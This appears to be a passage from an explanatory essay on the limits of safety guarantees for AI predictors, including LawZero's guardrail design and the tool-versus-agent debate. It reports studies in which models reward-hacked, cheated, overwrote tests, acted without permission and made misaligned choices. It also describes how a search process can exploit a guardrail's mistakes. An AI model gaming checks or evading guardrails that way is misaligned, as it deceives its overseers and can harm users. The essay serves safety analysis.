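As a remedy, Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision and the order of operations, and having the verifier follow exactly the same steps. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with the same number of decimal places and so limits the rounding error. A verifier could also widen its range for each sum by the largest error that any order of addition could cause. The extra width is small for weights of ordinary size but more than 1 for a sum that contains 2⁵³, so the verifier would not approve the rigged network.

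The competition has also had to deal with rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a claim while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input of a counterexample must obey the rules exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that submitted it still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result against verifiers that proved the claim.

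### Inputs outside the proved set

Even if the arithmetic is right, a proof holds only for a specified set of inputs, and the sets that verifiers can handle are often tiny. One group of networks in the competition recognises objects in a room from a robot's camera. The winner settled 99 of the 100 claims about these networks, but the claims concern camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. Robustness proofs for image classifiers cover only images close to particular test images, and a new photograph will almost certainly not be among them.

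Another network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. To make verification feasible, its designers replaced the camera with a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Nine verifiers settled all 60 claims about the combined networks. These proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, and real camera images may include a puddle or a parked lorry that it never generates.

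With text, even describing the right set of inputs is difficult. The chatbot filters in the competition receive each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. The claims cover a box that contains one sentence and some of its paraphrases. Most points in that box probably match no sentence, and a user may find a new paraphrase that falls outside it.

For simple inputs, the scaffold can check whether each case is in the proved set and withhold the output if it isn't. This would work well for the sepsis score, where the set might be a range for each blood measurement. The check would catch laboratory results reported in the wrong units if the wrong numbers fell outside the ranges. The hospital would need another way to treat patients whose scores the system withheld, and they may well be the most unusual and most seriously ill.

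### Harms without a formula

A verifier can only check a property that is written as a formula, and nobody has a formula for the harms that matter most. A robustness proof shows that a label stays the same under small changes to the input, but not that the label is correct. The ACAS Xu proofs cover only the network's advice, so whether two aircraft collide still depends on the sensors and on how each aircraft responds.

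Where the relevant part of the world follows known equations, designers can build those equations into the problem. One group of networks in the competition predicts how to run a power grid. Their designers added layers that use the physics of alternating current to calculate how far each prediction would break the grid's limits. A proof about the combined network therefore concerns whether its predictions would overload power lines. The winner settled 68 of 69 claims. For the simulated drone, the designers used a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion, so the proof applies to a real drone only to the extent that the imitation is accurate.

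For an oracle, the missing equations describe how its readers respond. Suppose a verifier proves that a network never outputs a failure probability above 0.2 for a certain class of banks. If publishing a forecast p makes the actual probability of failure 0.3 + 0.5p, as in the earlier example, that probability is at most 0.4. If depositors react more strongly, so that it is 0.3 + 0.8p, it can reach 0.46, even though the proof about the network is still valid.

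LawZero's definition of a dangerous predictor does not supply a usable formula either, because it relies on the exact posterior.

Verifiers could check whether a small predictor's answers are consistent with each other. A developer might want to prove that the probabilities of an event and its opposite always add up to 1, within a small margin, or that a worse blood result never lowers the predicted risk. Such claims compare two runs of the same network, and the competition's standard language for stating claims couldn't express them properly until a new version appeared in 2026. In one of the first tests to use that version, verifiers checked 50 claims that an ACAS Xu output always moves in the expected direction, and the leading verifiers found counterexamples to all 50. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but an inconsistency like this is a definite fault that ordinary testing might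 miss.

### Machine-written proofs for ordinary software

Formal proofs about ordinary software are becoming easier to produce. Language models can already write many verified programs, as in the benchmark that ARIA cites. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal verification mainstream.

People can trust machine-written proofs without trusting the model that wrote them. As Kleppmann explains, a separate program checks every proof and rejects invalid ones, so the model has to try again. The checker is small, and people have verified it too. Neural network verifiers mostly lack this safeguard. When a verifier finds a counterexample, anyone can confirm it by running the network, but when it reports a proof, the user usually has to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that others can check as a long-term goal for verifiers.

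Software proofs concern code that people or AI systems wrote in steps, with each function doing a job that someone can state. A prover can check such a program one function at a time against a precise requirement, such as "never reads outside its own memory". In a trained network, no one specified what each neuron does, and a requirement like "gives safe advice" isn't precise enough to prove. A model that is good at proving things about code therefore can't simply apply the same skill to a network that produces a sepsis score.

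It could, however, verify the software that runs the network. A proof that this software always performs the same operations in the same order, at a known precision, would give network verifiers the exact computation to check, which Szász and colleagues say they need. The proof would show that the computer multiplies and adds the weights as intended, regardless of what the network predicts.

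## Checking the larger system in which the predictor is used

A proof about a predictor covers its answers to questions. Most organisations would run the predictor inside a larger program that picks the questions, stores the answers and acts on some of them. That program can be dangerous even if every answer is correct. AI safety researchers have argued about this since at least 2012, when the debate was about "tool AI".

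### The tool AI debate

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a review of a charity that worked on AI risk, proposed that very capable AI should work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. In his description, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains the result to its user, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate these steps, so they could leave out the execution and keep most of the benefit with much less danger. He expected advanced AI to take this form by default, because practically all existing software could already run this way.

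Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, objected that a planning tool is much more complicated than its English description suggests. It cannot examine every possible plan, so its shortcuts partly determine which plan it finds. Users often can't check the plan either. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, and nobody can confirm that a DNA sequence makes a protein that cures cancer just by reading it. If the designers try to fix this by scoring plans on how well users understand them, the program has to choose its explanations for their effect on users.

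Yudkowsky also denied that most software waits for approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because asking a person first would be more trouble than it was worth.

Gwern's first prediction in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is that agents will beat tool AIs commercially. If human review takes half the time of each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. People may also start to make the results worse. In chess contests between teams of humans and computers, the humans at first improved the computers' play, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, decided more and more games.

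The second prediction is that agents will also be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent performs at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't cover safety.

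The commercial prediction has come true. By 2026 the leading AI companies were selling agents that write and run code with little supervision. Like Gwern's essay, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies build agents because users want them and they make business sense. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, so society would need security measures to stop them.

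The prediction about intelligence has been less accurate. Language models acquired much of their general ability by predicting a fixed body of text, and developers later added tools and trained the models with rewards. This fits the idea that a capable system can start as a predictor. But because calculating was separate from acting, developers could also easily add the ability to act. Gwern points out that GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could already imitate agents well.

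The forum post *Tools want to become agents* suggests another way a tool could become an agent. If its owner asks for the best plan using the resources available, the tool might recommend using itself as an agent, since it could be the owner's most effective resource. The companies that built today's agents had plenty of reasons to do so without a tool recommending it.

### Turning forecasts into actions

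Suppose a company has an honest, static predictor and wants customers to renew their subscriptions. An ordinary program can turn the predictor into an agent in five steps:

1. List some messages that the company could send to a customer.
2. For each message, ask the predictor how likely the customer is to renew if the company sends it.
3. Keep the message with the highest probability.
4. Send it.
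5. Add the customer's reply to the next set of questions, and start again.

A tool would stop after step 3 and show the result to an employee. Adding step 4 takes perhaps one more line of code. Step 5 lets the program carry out a plan over many messages, although the predictor has no memory.

In this invented example, the named harm is a customer losing money because of a misleading claim. The last column compares each message with sending nothing, which carries a 1 per cent risk.

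| Message | Chance of renewal | Chance of harm | Increase in log-odds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | 40% | 1% | 0 |
| Offer of a discount | 55% | 1% | 0 |
| "Prices may rise soon" | 62% | 1.5% | 0.41 |
| "Your price doubles tomorrow" (false) | 70% | 30% | 3.7 |

Without a guardrail, the program sends the false claim. The predictor's forecast is accurate, because 70 per cent of customers would renew. But the whole system is an agent, because it picks messages for their effect on renewals.

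A guardrail that withholds any message with an increase of 0.5 or more would block the false claim. The program would then send the vague warning about prices, which is the most misleading message the guardrail allows. If this warning went to 100,000 customers, 500 more of them would lose money than if the company had offered the discount.

The program's search can also find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 harmful messages. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 per cent if a program proposes ten harmful messages, and 63 per cent if it proposes 1,000. A test on typical messages would therefore understate the risk from a program that tries many messages and keeps whichever works best.

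### Putting the agency in audited code

Bengio and colleagues accept that people may build agents around the predictor, but they want any agency to be in the scaffold, under written rules that auditors can read, with the predictor as a guardrail. The scaffold may even take proposals from an untrusted agent. Fornasiere and colleagues apply the same idea inside the design, letting the component that generates ideas produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as a neutral estimator evaluates them.

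Auditing the code is worthwhile, but it reveals only the rule the program follows. Someone could read the five-step program in a minute without foreseeing that it would mislead customers, because that depends on the list of messages and the predictor's estimates. An auditor would also need to run the program on many cases and check which messages it chooses.

The company's program would probably fall outside the rules that Bengio and colleagues list as acceptable, since none of those rules involves pursuing a commercial goal such as renewals. They present the list as sufficient for their analysis and leave more capable kinds of agent to future work.

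That work has become central to LawZero's plans. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio acknowledged that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents". He accepted that his earlier presentations, which stressed the lack of agency, could have been better. After the guardrail, the next step would be to build an agent from the honest predictor by asking it how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The host replied that critics had once raised this possibility as an objection, because converting the predictor into an agent seemed too easy.

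Bengio's main worry about such an agent is the search for mistakes described above. If developers train a clever policy (the part that proposes actions) separately from its guardrail, the policy may learn to find actions that the guardrail misjudges, much as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's rules. Part of his solution is for the predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can reject an action when the answer about it is unreliable. This should help when the predictor can detect that a case is unfamiliar. It would help less when both the answer and the reliability estimate are wrong, and a strong search would tend to find those cases too.

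According to Wiblin, who conducted the interview in April 2026, Bengio has extended the design and believes that the agent can keep the predictor's guarantees. The July paper contains no proof of this. Bengio also concedes that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, which no theorem about the predictor can prevent.

Another option is to limit what people may ask. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting users ask only factual questions, and none about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. This would block the easiest way to get the predictor to imitate an agent, but it might not block the five-step program. "Will the pressure fall if this valve opens?" is a factual question about a machine, and a program that submitted it for every valve could run a chemical plant.

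### Many small increases in risk

A guardrail that checks answers one at a time can allow a large total risk. Suppose a harm has a probability of 1 in a million if the system releases no answers, and each released answer adds 0.01 to its log-odds. One release raises the probability to about 1.01 in a million, an increase too small for any sensible guardrail to block.

If the effects add up, 1,000 releases add 10 to the log-odds:

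- The starting log-odds are ln(0.000001/0.999999), or −13.8.
- Adding 10 gives −3.8.
- The odds are then e^(−3.8), or about 0.022 to 1, which is a probability of about 2.2 per cent.

The harm has become more than 20,000 times as likely, although every answer passed a check that allowed increases fifty times as large.

The obvious remedy is to set a fixed limit for the whole deployment and divide it equally among the releases. LawZero's A_safe, which caps the total increase in log-odds, can serve as that limit. If A_safe is 0.5, the odds of harm may rise by at most 65 per cent in total, and with n releases the threshold for each is 0.5/n.

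| Number of releases | Probability of harm if each adds 0.01 | Threshold per release with a total budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 in a million | 0.01 |
| 500 | 148 in a million | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 0.0005 |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 0.00025 |

With 1,000 releases planned, the system would have to withhold every answer that added 0.01. It would also need to measure extremely small differences, because an increase of 0.0005 in the log-odds raises a probability of 1 in a million by only 5 in 10 billion. Errors that affect both estimates equally would cancel out when the guardrail compares the estimates, but the remaining errors would probably be much larger than this difference.

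A running account would waste less of the budget. The scaffold would subtract each answer's increase from it, so harmless answers would use none, and would stop releasing answers when nothing was left. In the example, it could release 50 answers that each added 0.01. But a hostile user could use up the budget by asking enough risky questions, and the system would then stop answering everyone. Resetting the account each day would avoid this, but if the effects last and the system uses 0.5 a day, the probability of harm reaches 77 per cent after 30 days.

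LawZero's floor for small probabilities can also hide increases in risk. With the floor at 1 in 10,000, the running total of counted increases starts to rise only after the first 460 releases, and the system stops when the risk is about 1.6 in 10,000, roughly 160 times its original level.

Dividing a budget assumes that the effects add up, and they may not. A thousand people who read the same warning may do no more harm than a hundred, while two answers that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. For a fixed sequence of answers, there is a way to measure the steps that makes them add up exactly. Let L_k be the log-odds of harm if the system releases the first k answers and then falls silent. The total increase is

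L_n − L₀ = (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₁) + … + (L_n − L_(n−1)).

If each bracket is at most A_safe/n, the total is at most A_safe. LawZero's guardrail tests each answer while leaving the rule for all other questions unchanged, so its measurements need not add up to the total. Bengio and colleagues say that whoever deploys the system must establish how the individual increases relate to the total. They mention fixed thresholds, running budgets and resets, but leave the details to future work.

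### Feedback with frozen weights

Even if a static predictor's weights never change, the system that uses it can adapt to its own effects if a scaffold adds recent results to each question. In the earlier bank example, a static predictor that read the latest failure rate before each forecast might drift towards 0.6, as the retrained system did.

The wording of the question matters a lot. Suppose the scaffold gives the predictor a list of past forecasts with their average quadratic scores and asks which forecast would score best. The honest answer is 1, the forecast that causes the most failures. The predictor can give this answer without trying to score well itself, because the scaffold asked how to get a good score.

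*Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues (2024), showed that such loops occur with language models. In one experiment, a model that could see its earlier attempts repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging. The tweets became more engaging and more toxic. In another, models used simulated software tools that sometimes returned errors. When a payment failed because an account held too little money, for instance, a model might move money from another account without permission. The models' weights stayed the same throughout. The researchers recommend testing over many rounds of feedback, because a single round can miss the problem.

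Other experiments later that year found similar effects. Jane Pan and colleagues, in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one language model revise essays using scores from another. The scores rose, but human readers' opinion of the essays did not improve as much. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, Leo McKee-Reid and colleagues let models reflect on their results between attempts at a task. Some models discovered ways to cheat that they rarely or never found on a first attempt.

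These models all had something to improve, such as engagement or a score, so the results apply more to scaffolds that set goals than to predictors that answer unrelated questions. But they show that a system can adapt to feedback even when its weights are frozen.

LawZero's predictor is static, but the guardrail's questions may include a history of earlier questions. This history helps to catch answers that are dangerous only in combination, but it also gives the system a memory, so a designer has to decide what to include. A list of released answers is probably enough to detect dangerous combinations, and leaving out the scores would make it harder for the system to learn which answers succeeded.

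### Answers that reach later training data

A predictor's answers can also affect its successors, because people quote them online, journalists write about them, and developers collect the resulting text to train the next version. LawZero's rules allow this. Bengio and colleagues argue that training does not reward the current version for manipulating future data, because its dataset is fixed. But mistakes in its answers can still spread to later versions.

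Suppose a claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and each independent source that repeats it doubles the odds. Ten such sources would raise the probability to 99 per cent. But if all ten copied the claim from one answer by the old predictor, they should count as one source, which would raise the probability only to 18 per cent. LawZero's rewriting step records who said what, but a newspaper that copied the predictor may not say so. Developers could reduce the problem by keeping every released answer and searching new data for copies.

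Text about AI may affect language models more directly. A model trained on many stories of deceptive AI systems might behave similarly when its prompt describes it as an AI. Two sets of experiments have tested this.

- Nathan Hu, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on invented documents which described Anthropic's Claude as a system that often cheats to get higher rewards. The documents discussed cheating without demonstrating it. The models became more sycophantic, and in some coding tasks they overwrote the tests that were meant to check their work. Further training like that used for commercial models removed the most serious behaviour.
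- Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. Extra documents about misbehaving AI increased misaligned choices in test scenarios. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced them from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

So text about AI misbehaviour can make a model misbehave, at least when developers add a lot of it to the training data. Both studies used artificial documents in larger amounts than training data would normally contain, and the second used models far smaller than the leading ones. Neither study shows how much of the misbehaviour in commercial models comes from such text.

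LawZero's predictor might be less vulnerable, because its dataset would record a story about a deceptive AI only as something someone wrote. Questions about its own released answers also fix those answers in advance, so it doesn't have to predict how an AI like itself would behave. Nobody has yet tested whether this protection works in a trained system. An oracle made from an ordinary language model has neither safeguard, and its developers would need to examine how the training text portrays AI.

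### What to check before relying on a guarantee

A judge can test for memory by asking the same questions in a different order. Apart from random variation, a system without memory should give the same answers. This test misses memory outside the system. For example, the scaffold might retrieve a web page today that quotes yesterday's forecast. So the judge also needs a list of everything that can enter a question, showing which items earlier answers could have changed.

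For retraining, the judge should mainly check whether the guarantee ends when the weights change. The scaffold could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights with the one given in the proof, and refuse to run if they differ. The judge should also ask who or what prepared the new version. According to Wiblin's summary, Bengio's most urgent request to AI companies is not to use untrusted AI systems to design the next generation. An untrusted system that rewrote LawZero's training data or wrote its training code could undermine the proof's assumptions before training began.

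If several predictors are in use, they need a shared budget, because their effects can add up even when each one meets its own guarantee. Ten copies that each stay within a budget of 0.5 could together add 5 to the log-odds of a rare harm, making it 148 times as likely.

Copies can also cause harm when each guardrail's calculation is correct. Suppose two companies run the same predictor, and either company's answer to a certain question would let an attacker into a power station. If each guardrail calculates that the other company will release its answer anyway, withholding appears to make no difference, so both companies release the answer and the attack succeeds. If the guardrails shared a record and decided in turn, the second would withhold its answer whenever the first had done so, and the first decision would again affect whether the attack succeeds. LawZero's proof covers a single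 predictor and does not deal with such cases.

Finally, the judge should check that withholding an answer is safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option, and state that other cases need a separate analysis. The earlier hospital alarm is such a case. Suppose the named harm, which is the only harm the guardrail is designed to check for, is a dangerous reaction to the drugs that the specialist team uses. The alarm makes this reaction more likely, so the guardrail might withhold the alarm, and the death rate among severely ill patients would go back up from 30 to 45 per cent.

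A missing forecast can also convey information, as it did with the counterfactual oracle. If a guardrail withholds forecasts only for banks in trouble, depositors may learn to treat a missing forecast like a forecast of 0.8. In the bank example, 70 per cent of those banks would then fail, compared with 60 per cent after the self-consistent forecast. If the guardrail were still based on a 30 per cent failure rate after a missing forecast, it would keep withholding forecasts even though this caused more failures.

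Stopping an agent halfway through a task can be worse than letting it finish or never starting it. If a guardrail blocks a program partway through moving a hospital's records to a new database, some records may be in neither the old database nor the new one. The designers need to specify a safe fallback for each stage, such as restoring the old database, and the proof has to cover these fallbacks too.
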